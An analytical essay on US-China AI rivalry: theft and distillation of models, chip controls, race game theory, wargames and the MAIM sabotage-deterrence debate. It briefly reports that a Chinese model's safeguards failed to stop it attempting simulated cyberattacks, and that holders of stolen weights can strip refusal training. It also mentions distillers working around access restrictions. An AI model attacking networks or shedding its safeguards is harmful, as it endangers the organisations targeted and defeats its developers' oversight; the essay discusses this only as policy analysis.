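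The lead also depends on how fast the holder moves. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would wait six months longer for new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. A holder may therefore be able to slow down to calm its rival without losing as much of its lead as it fears.

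A leading government may not want to estimate how long its lead would last. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that many Americans still see China as catching up even though evaluations keep showing it behind. A government with that belief will keep trying to extend its lead, and a rival could conclude that the government wants permanent dominance.

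### Could theft calm the rivalry?

Security against theft may make the rival more anxious, since it removes one way of catching up. Mueller suggests, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that Chinese leaders might adopt a "fast follower" strategy, letting the Americans reach AGI first and expecting China to put it to better use. Attacking American labs would then be counterproductive, because it would destroy the source of what China hoped to copy, and espionage would become a priority. Mueller gives no evidence that Beijing thinks this way.

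The earlier example of a site under construction shows how much copying could matter. A rival facing a possible loss of 100 attacked at once if it put the chance of a real threat above 0.375. If a stolen copy would reduce that loss to 40, the rival would attack only above about 0.94. A holder that stops the copying just as it finishes hardening the site would bring the threshold back to 0.375.

Theft ended the American nuclear monopoly without a war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. The theft made the Soviet Union, the weaker side, more secure by shortening the period in which the United States might have fought to keep its monopoly. It also sped up the arms race. The Soviet test frightened Washington, and four months after announcing it President Truman ordered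 work on the hydrogen bomb.

A stolen AI model might also spread much further than a bomb design, which is useless without plutonium or uranium. The thief could pass the model to allies, publish it or lose it to another thief. Fearon points out that states have reasons not to use biological weapons, including the risk of retaliation and the danger to their own people. Those reasons may not deter an individual, and he expects more than one person would try to make a deadly pathogen if everyone on Earth could.

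The company's safeguards would not protect against this. A developer that runs its own model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but it can do none of these things with a stolen copy. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but UK AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse that training easily. Kimi K3, though not stolen, gives some idea of the danger. In the government tests, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

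Theft could also make the race closer. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that Chinese labs which extract American capabilities avoid the compute, engineering and safety costs of developing them. An American lab facing such competitors has less money for safety work and more reason to hurry. Anthropic warns of a "destabilizing neck-and-neck" race if China stays close behind, and calls for tighter controls on chips and distillation. The company would benefit commercially from both, but others without that interest share its concern. Brundage, for example, warns that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

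Secret theft can also leave the two governments disagreeing about who is stronger. A holder that doesn't know its model has been copied may make demands that the rival no longer needs to accept. The rival could correct the mistake only by revealing the theft, and it would then lose its access and perhaps its spies. In Fearon's account of war, such hidden strength is one of the main reasons bargains fail. Stealing the model might not reassure the rival much anyway, because with a sixteenth of the holder's compute, the rival could run far fewer copies of it.

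Theft seems a poor way to keep the peace. It calms a rival by making it confident that it can catch up, and the present gaps suggest that a large state can have that confidence without stealing weights. The holder still has reason to be cautious about blocking espionage, distillation, access to chips and the movement of staff all at once. A rival could see this as a deadline to act, much as it would if the holder were burying a data centre.

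### A capability that is also a product

The most capable models are commercial products, and a company that sells access to a model can't completely withhold its capabilities. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported Chinese campaigns to distil their models. The companies treat these campaigns as breaches of their terms of service, but they can't just forbid distillation, because it has many ordinary uses. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and that some, including OpenAI, sell tools for it.

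OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, although it expects attackers to find ways around the measures. The protection may cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. ChinaTalk describes resellers who offer Claude in China through foreign proxies. It also notes that programmers who use a model through its commercial interface have to see its code and actions, such as editing a file or running a test. An imitator can record these and train on them without seeing the hidden reasoning.

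Programming is also one of the abilities with the clearest military value. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The model needed the same understanding of code that a company would want for repairing its own software. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, adds that Chinese distillers mainly want step-by-step reasoning, the most expensive capability to build. Reasoning could also serve both civilian and military users, such as a bank or a general staff.

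Civilian research has often changed the military balance in this way. Pruet and colleagues give the example of the marine chronometer, a clock that let merchant ships work out their longitude but also let European navies reach countries that had previously been safe from them. A government that guarded only its warships to protect its naval advantage would have missed the chronometer.

The holder could keep its strongest model off the market and use it only for its own research and defence. That would prevent the rival from distilling that model, but the holder would lose much of the civilian benefit and the revenue that helps pay for the next model. It might also alarm the rival more, since a model outsiders can't use is harder to judge, and the rival may assume it has a military purpose.

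## Check whether the race moves to earlier stages

If the holder keeps its best model off the market, guards the weights and buries the data centre, a rival may be unable to buy, copy or destroy the model. The rival can still compete for the inputs to the next model by stockpiling chips, building its own chip factories, recruiting researchers, stealing research ideas or cutting off supplies that the holder needs. The holder can compete in the same ways.

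When the race moves to an earlier stage, the target changes, and there may be no attack. A deadline, by contrast, leads a rival to attack the same data centre sooner. For example, Chinese companies rushed to buy chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML as export rules tightened, and China accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2024. Most such moves are legal, and a government can lift an embargo much more easily than it can undo an air raid. But they draw in more countries, and they begin years before anyone knows whether the finished model will matter.

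The two problems can also combine. In July 1941 the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off most of its oil. Japan's leaders expected their navy to run short of fuel within about two years, and they attacked in December. An embargo on AI chips works more slowly, because the chips a country already owns keep running. But a country that expected to fall further behind every year might also decide to fight early.

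To test whether security caused a move, an analyst can ask whether the state would have made it even if the finished model had been easy to steal. For chips, the answer is often yes, because a state that steals the model needs them too. Suppose a rival has 10 units of effort. If it can steal the know-how using 1 unit, it can put 9 into chips. If it has to use 5 units on its own research instead, it has only 5 left for chips. Better protection of the finished model should therefore push a rival towards researchers and ideas more than towards chips.

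### American chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making them. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their rules on tools in 2023. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the US limits. The US blocked those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another weaker chip, the H20. In December 2024 the US also restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to move data quickly.

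The Trump administration then changed course twice. It stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to let them resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 the president said he would allow sales of the stronger H200 for a 25 per cent share, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case. Washington still restricted China's access to chips in November 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported. AI had also been on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that September, according to Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

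These controls can't have begun as a response to secure models. Washington announced them before ChatGPT was released, and two years later RAND concluded that nobody could reliably keep model weights from the most capable states. The Commerce Department said it wanted to slow China's military modernisation and prevent human rights abuses. A few weeks before the announcement, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that in some technologies the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". The later revenue shares suggest that money and trade bargaining mattered too.

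The risk that models will be stolen is a better reason to keep the chip controls. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage expects other states to stay close behind the United States by default, limited mainly by computing power. A government that expects thieves to get the weights can still try to keep them from getting the chips to run many copies. If American labs became much more secure, this argument for chip controls would weaken, though the argument about slowing China's own research would remain.

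In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed a rule that would require licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, add new limits on chip exports, and set security conditions for data centres abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

### China's replies

China has used its control of raw materials. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and other electronics. In December 2024 it banned their sale to the United States, a day after Washington issued its rule on memory. In April 2025 it began to require licences for seven rare earths, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, but this was a response to American tariffs.

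In October 2025 China announced wider export controls, with special scrutiny of exports for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. Of China's responses, this came closest to targeting the inputs to the holder's next model. Trump and Xi met three weeks later. China then suspended the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its trade blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Each government could see what the other had conceded and could restore its own controls if the other cheated. States would find it much harder to make such a bargain over a secret model.

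China's effort to make its own chips began long before American AI became hard to steal. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and added about $47 billion in 2024. American export controls gave it a stronger reason to continue, and in 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some chips that Washington was willing to let them buy. Beijing seems to have cared more about ending its dependence on Nvidia than about getting the best chips that year.

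Some of the competition has moved to other places and other areas of AI, rather than to earlier stages. Brundage cites a 2025 report that Chinese AI companies were flying suitcases of hard drives abroad to get around the chip restrictions, and he notes that a country can operate data centres outside its borders. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that Beijing's priorities and constraints on the industry are leading Chinese developers to compete in other areas of AI progress.

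### Limits on who may use the models

A company that limits who may use its model directly protects the finished product. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. Imitators turned to resellers to keep pursuing the same product.

There is some sign of a contest over people and ideas. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. That is consistent with Beijing thinking Chinese ideas were worth stealing, but it doesn't show that American security had pushed anyone towards stealing them.

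So far, states have competed for inputs more because they fear a rival's progress and want leverage in trade than because finished models are secure. That could change if security improves.

### Why two cautious states might still race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that pays less attention to safety. The country that builds AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse or losing control of the AI.

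If the other country is cautious, accelerating pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Let *A* be 100, *B* be 40 and *x* be 0.3, so that the left side is 12. If *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. But when both accelerate, they have the same even chance as before and each is 10 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is 15, neither country gains by accelerating first. But if one does, the other should follow, because it will bear the shared cost anyway, so both can stay cautious only if each trusts the other to do so.

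The model has no variable for security, but security would affect *B*, which includes what the loser can copy or buy from the winner. Suppose *c* is 15 and both countries are cautious. If the likely winner's AI model becomes impossible to steal and *B* falls from 40 to 20, the gain from accelerating rises from 12 to 16, which exceeds *c*, so both countries race. Security might also lower *c*, since fewer terrorists would get hold of the AI model, which is good in itself but also makes racing more attractive. This is the best theoretical reason to expect that protecting the finished AI model would intensify the race to build it.

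The result changes if each country that accelerates adds its own 15 to the shared cost. A country then no longer gains by following a reckless rival, and when *B* is 40, each country does best by being cautious, whatever the other does. Abraham and colleagues also note that the countries in their model agree about the risks and rewards, but real governments may not.

In a longer version of the game, AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and the countries earn smaller benefits until it does. They can agree to be cautious, and if one breaks the agreement, the other can punish it by accelerating from then on. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 5, so both countries would accelerate in a single-round race. Suppose also that each country earns 3 a round while both are cautious, 1 while both accelerate, and 4 while it accelerates alone.

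If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and breaking it about 68. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping it is worth 63 and breaking it 65.5, so the agreement fails. Punishment takes time and requires each country to notice cheating, which is harder when a holder hides its work to protect it.

### Does it help to know how the rival is doing?

An earlier model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), suggests that knowing about rivals can be dangerous. In the model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus care wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the team's level of care. Each team values its own safe AI at 1 and a rival's at 1 −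 *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

Suppose two teams know everything about each other, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses care *s*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ. Winning this way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore overtakes if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader takes no more care than that. With *e* at 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's care is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

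If neither team knows even its own capability, only that both lie between 0 and 0.5, and *e* is still 0.5, both choose care of 0.5. If they knew both teams' capabilities, they would choose care of only a third on average, because the leader takes less care when the race is close. This knowledge therefore raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues also found that more teams and more enmity increase the danger.

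In this model, a holder that hid its progress could make everyone safer. But the model is about accidents, and its teams can't attack each other. Between states, secrecy could make generals more frightened, even if it made engineers hurry less. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes later work that treats the race as a problem of trust, because racing also raises the risk of a war between great powers and of losing control of AI. If each state would rather stop as long as the others do, everyone is safer when each state knows that the others have stopped.

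### When sabotage is a move in the game

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models games in which players can damage each other's AI programmes. In the first, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The outcome gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" that come from AGI breakthroughs, repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds shared risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous capabilities, and AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

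Shared risks can remove the incentive to sabotage, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the attacker gains 2 from an act of sabotage and the victim loses 3, both countries sabotage and each ends up 1 worse off. If each act also creates a risk with an expected loss of more than 2 for each country, neither gains from sabotage.

Root and Abraham et al. disagree about the effect of repeated rounds. In the RAND race model, repetition can help because a country that is cheated can punish the cheat later. That works only if the cheated country will still be able to punish, which is less certain once a wonder weapon could end the contest.

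Protection could reduce what a rival gains from sabotage, and sabotage would stop if the rival expected to lose more than it gained. But the holder would also have to protect its inputs. If it protected only the data centre, a rival could attack the power supply or a chip supplier, perhaps in a country with no influence over the race.

### What happens when people play the race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a simulated AI race, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams act as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the other teams have chosen. It can keep either choice secret. At the end, a dice roll usually decides whether the most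 advanced AI is safe.

Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. Players also competed for researchers, compute and data. In about a third of the most recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly to gain compute, and its forces invaded to take TSMC's chip factories. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable.

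Armed force seldom mattered before the end of a game, and when it did, players usually used it over Taiwan. In quite a few games, the side that was behind later attacked the leader to stop it from building the most advanced AI, so the contest over chips did not replace the final attack.

The game did not test security, though. Its rules gave teams "cyber power" and secret actions, which encouraged spying, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not compare games with well-protected labs to games with badly protected ones. Players who attacked near the end also faced the consequences only briefly. The findings come from the recollections of three people who designed and ran the game, and who filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI risk or hoped to. Even so, no team delayed its most advanced AI over an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators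 offered that choice in almost every game.

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants advise the American president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of one scenario. Participants first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then asks for government support, claiming it has already reached AGI.

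Many participants wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules or access to classified data. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it recommended more aggressive action. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were more willing to give up some American advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. The exercise supports the earlier point that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter, but the participants were advising an imaginary president and risked nothing.

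A rival may also attack the public's willingness to accept AI. In seven RAND games played between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploited American anger over lost jobs and AI safety, and the scenario then escalated to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* reports that players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. A guarded data centre still needs workers, electricity and local consent, and whoever stirs up a protest against it may be harder to identify than whoever fires a missile at it.

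A newer RAND game, Breakwater, addresses preventive attack more directly. It tests when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force against a rival's AI ecosystem, and how beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect the risks it will take (RAND, *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, 2026). RAND treats the early plays as a source of hypotheses. A useful next step would be to play the same crisis with secure and insecure model weights and see whether the players choose different targets.

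### Would a faster race be safer?

The struggle over inputs could last for years, and contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether governments should want it to end quickly. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend. She points to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. She argues that faster progress would shorten the uncertain period if governments could also track that progress. AGI might then help leaders see how an adversary would interpret a blockade or a threat.

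Kreps does not think speed is enough. She assumes that governments and leading companies can see signs of progress such as test results and the scale of training. She also admits that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The signals she proposes include records of computing power and energy use, which needn't expose the weights. Her argument therefore allows a state to protect its weights but not to hide its whole programme.

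Brundage thinks speed is the danger because competitors cut corners. He notes that AI companies now typically give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He fears a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict before people can understand it. The Cold War powers had years to develop hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

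Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about timing. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expects AI to do almost every valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Anthropic's forecast for its own systems is much closer to Brundage's. If he is right, governments will get the speed Kreps wants, whether or not they have built the transparency she considers necessary.

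A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when each claim would hold. If the uncertain period lasts 20 years and carries a 2 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 33 per cent. If faster progress cuts the period to 5 years and the annual risk rises to 6 per cent, the total falls to about 27 per cent, and Kreps is right. If the annual risk rises to 10 per cent, the total is about 41 per cent, and Brundage is right. Faster progress reduces the total risk in this example only if the annual risk rises less than about fourfold, and nobody has good evidence on how much it would rise.

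Kreps also cannot assume that openness will make everyone safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that can see how close the race is take fewer precautions. Openness could therefore reduce the risk of war while raising the risk of an accident. A government that publishes its progress would need some way to stop its own companies from using a rival's progress as a reason to skip safety work.

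Brundage wants common safety and security standards, with checks that each side can trust. He suggests that the United States and China might even prefer each other's AI to be well protected, much as each would generally rather the other had secure control of its nuclear weapons. Neither wants terrorists or smaller states to steal the most capable models. If both governments saw the security of model weights this way, they could protect their models together and have less reason to fear each other's security measures.

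## Choose between protection, deliberate exposure and spare capacity

Brundage hopes that governments might come to welcome each other's security measures. Until they do, a state that holds AI capabilities has to decide how much protection to build, knowing that its rival may see that protection as a threat. Mueller writes in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." A buried data centre is hard to destroy, so a rival loses its means of stopping the programme if it turns out to be dangerous.

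### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller describes three approaches a state can take to avert a preventive attack: protecting its programme, threatening to retaliate, or reassuring the rival and rewarding it for holding back.

Protection works even if the rival believes nothing the holder says, but it slows the holder's research. The delay matters most to a holder that places great value on reaching AGI first. Mueller also counts as protection attacks that disable the rival's means of attack before the rival can use them. Between the United States and China, such attacks could start a major war.

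Threatening retaliation looks cheaper, at least for the United States, which already pays for armed forces that can fight China. Mueller thinks its nuclear and conventional forces may do much to discourage a large attack, because crippling the American AI industry would take more than a few low-casualty strikes. A threat of nuclear retaliation isn't believable below some level of damage, and neither side knows that level in advance. A government can announce a red line, but the rival may then go right up to it. Threatening to retaliate only against the rival's AI programme may not be enough either. A state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own programme in exchange for damage to the leader's more advanced one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess.

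A state could try to reassure its rivals through joint research, openness about its AI programme, or deliberately leaving the programme open to attack. But reputations change slowly, and foreign governments tend to notice whatever fits their suspicions. Sharing technology also makes the rival stronger. Leaving the programme open to attack reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could punish the state severely enough to matter. The American AI industry is so large, and belongs to so many companies, that Washington would struggle to make it vulnerable even if it wanted to.

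### The argument for leaving projects exposed

MAIM, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, turns that vulnerability into a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument and answer its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They start from the claim that a state with sole access to superintelligence could develop weapons nobody else could match, and might even overcome nuclear deterrence. Other states could not rely on its promise to use that power peacefully. They would also be in danger if the state lost control of the AI, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

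The most plausible route to such a lead is an *intelligence recursion*, Hendrycks and colleagues' term for AI systems doing AI research without people, with each generation building the next. A lead of a few months might then become overwhelming. Rivals would sabotage the project rather than wait for that, perhaps starting with covert interference in training runs and, if nothing else worked, ending with missile strikes on data centres. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

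Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the AI powers, because data centres are easy to sabotage. To make the situation safer, they propose that states tell each other which activities they would sabotage and how they would escalate, let inspectors check some of their work, and avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country like Russia, whose own AI programme is weak, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. This is the best argument for exposure, because a state that can still interfere has a choice other than war or submission.

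A government might not like the practical consequences of exposure. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, says that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should want companies to build data centres in remote places, so that a rival could wreck one without killing many people. Mueller mentions the opposite idea, placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. That would do more to deter a strike, but it would also make a strike harder to keep limited.

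Delaney adds that supporters of MAIM should not want labs to reach SL5, the highest level on RAND's security scale. With weaker cybersecurity, a rival could see more of what a lab was doing and could stop the work without missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, so their policy needs security that stops criminals but not intelligence services. SL3 comes close, since it should keep out criminal gangs but not the leading states. However, it would expose labs to every leading state, including Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't compete in other ways.

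### Could a rival see the danger in time?

The threat of sabotage can keep the peace only if a rival can spot a dangerous project early, recognise when it becomes intolerable, and stop it with an attack that doesn't grow into a war. Critics have challenged all of these conditions.

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that spying on foreign AI is already part of an intelligence service's job, and that most labs are poorly secured. Delaney agrees that the United States probably can't hide its technical progress from China. But he doubts that this settles the matter, because forecasting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than tracking its development. Influential people in China also seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be taken by surprise even with excellent spies.

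Soon after MAIM was published, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND argued against it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and strike on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor intelligence would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, and that MAIM at least adds talks and inspections. This fairly answers the charge that MAIM creates mutual fear, but MAIM also turns sabotage from a last resort into a standing policy, which gives a nervous government more occasions to act on a mistake.

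Hendrycks and Khoja think recursion would clearly justify sabotage. David Abecassis, another critic, argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if the time turned out to be shorter. Delaney raises a different problem, that a government could add chips and enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would seem worth a crisis.

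Hendrycks and Khoja don't think a red line has to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. Nobody knows exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would never fire.

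These examples help less than they seem to. Both sides can recognise a blackout or an aircraft over Estonia, even if they disagree about the proper response. In AI research, machines take over the work gradually while human researchers are still employed. If Anthropic's systems take over the work of large research teams, as the company thinks possible in 2027, a rival would have to judge from outside when they had taken over all the research.

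### Could it stop the project without a war?

Sabotage has become easier to imagine since Iran's drone attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The Intercept (2026) describes them as the first deliberate attacks on private data centres in military history. Owners protect these buildings against intruders but not against drones and missiles, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), so a hostile state can also gain leverage by threatening to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centres give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, and that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

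Iran damaged a few buildings close to its own territory, a far smaller task than stopping the American or the Chinese AI industry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MAIM's threat is much more credible against one enormous project than against an industry. Delaney notes that a saboteur may not have to destroy anything, because a rival that corrupted a training run, or merely claimed to have done so, might leave the United States unable to trust its own models for military work.

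Hendrycks and Khoja expect an attacker to start with mild measures and move to harsher ones, each showing how seriously it takes the matter. Delaney agrees and expects China to start with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. But the victim has to read the signal correctly, and a small act of sabotage could be either a demand to stop or preparation for a larger attack. Mueller thinks leaders generally avoid knowingly taking large risks, and that major wars are the easiest to deter because the harm they would do is obvious. He worries more about small, deniable attacks, which look safe to the attacker and can escalate.

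### Does the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues object that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter a state from pursuing superintelligence. The state loses its programme whether it gives up or a rival sabotages it, so it might as well try.

Some invented numbers show when this is right. Suppose a successful bid is worth 100 to a state and a slower, more open programme is worth 30. Let *s* be the chance that sabotage defeats the bid, and *L* what the state has left if it does. The state does better with the slower programme if

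100(1 − *s*) + *Ls* < 30.

If sabotage only returns the state to the slower programme, *L* is 30 and the threat never deters it, because even sabotage that is certain to succeed (*s* = 1) leaves the state indifferent. If sabotage leaves the state with nothing, the threat deters it once *s* is above 0.7. If *L* is 20, *s* has to be above 0.875. For MAIM to deter a state, sabotage therefore has to leave it worse off than if it had never made a bid, and the attacker has to do that without starting a war.

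Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. Threats aimed at especially risky methods, such as recursion, would steer the state towards safer ones, and it would have to divert money and effort from research to defences. If defences cost the bidder 15 in the example, sabotage deters it once *s* is above about 0.79, even when *L* is 30. But the bidder buys defences to lower *s*, and good defences may make the bid worthwhile again.

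Hendrycks and Khoja also think that a state that built defences and refused to talk, despite escalating sabotage, would have shown its "belligerent intentions". This is the weakest part of their case, because a government that someone is sabotaging has good reason to harden its data centres whether or not it wants to dominate anyone. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran answered suspected Israeli sabotage by digging into Pickaxe Mountain.

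Mazarr sees another perverse incentive in the threat of sabotage. It rewards whoever moves fastest, because a state that reached superintelligence before the other side attacked could then prevent the attack. He also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on both sides being ready to strike first, whereas peace then depended on neither superpower being able to gain by doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two systems differ. They argue that MAIM rests on disrupting a project rather than retaliating for an attack, so it doesn't need a secure second strike and can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur. That removes one of Mueller's problems with deterrence by punishment, but a victim who can't identify the saboteur won't know whom to negotiate with.

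### How likely is MAIM to work?

Delaney divides the argument into three claims and estimates the chance that each is true. In the example, the United States is ahead, but the roles could be reversed.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | Nuclear deterrence may survive, and Chinese leaders may dismiss the idea |
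| If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | About 60% | Fear of escalation, or confidence that it can catch up |
| If so, the United States backs down | About 60% | American hawks may prevail, or the attacks may fail |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate raises the result to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15. Delaney's definition also leaves out MAIM's best outcome, in which the threat deters the United States from racing and China never has to attack. The second claim would be false in that case.

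In the same estimates, China attacks in 42 per cent of cases, and in about 17 per cent of all cases it attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Not all of those refusals would end in war, since the United States might simply move its training runs and carry on. Still, there are about two American refusals for every three retreats, which is a high proportion for a system meant to keep the peace.

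Delaney doesn't say that everyone should oppose MAIM. Someone who expects a rushed superintelligence to escape human control may accept some risk of war to slow it down, while someone who fears nuclear winter more will not. People who want the United States to race should want hardened data centres, training spread over many sites and a promise of severe retaliation. He thinks some measures are worth taking in either case, including research on verification and on keeping AI systems under control.

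### Mazarr's alternative

Mazarr's own proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, centres on resilience, whereas MAIM centres on sabotage. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes and would show restraint in using new capabilities. They would also try to learn as much as possible about each other's progress, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make their societies able to withstand attacks and accidents.

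It depends on a different forecast. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. A model may become superhuman at software while biologists still have to wait for their experiments. In that case no government faces a single moment at which it must strike or submit. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also view the competition as gradual, and think that using AI across the economy matters as much as having the best model. He expects the more immediate danger to come from a series of smaller harms, such as a home-made pathogen or an attack on a power grid, which bombing a foreign data centre would do little about.

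Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that national security can't rest on the hope that recursion fails. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold would change his analysis, but thinks his strategy would still soften the shock.

Two parts of his proposal are also in tension. He wants each state to gather as much intelligence as it can about the other's programme, but he also suggests that each hide and disperse its own. If both succeed at hiding, neither gets the information that is supposed to reassure it. The parts that don't rely on concealment, such as spare equipment and practice in running essential services after an attack, avoid this problem.

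### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller rely even more on resilience. Their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, combines a more resilient AI ecosystem with ways to counter the military capabilities that AI might give an adversary. The United States would aim to avoid disaster however the technology develops, and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards. It would not try to win the race to AGI or to slow anyone down.

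Resilience gives the rival less to gain from attacking the United States, while countermeasures give the United States less reason to attack the rival. An American president who expects the country to cope with Chinese AGI has less need to prevent it. If a state guarding its own monopoly is the more likely attacker, as Burdette and Demelash concluded, reassuring the leading state may matter as much as discouraging its rival.

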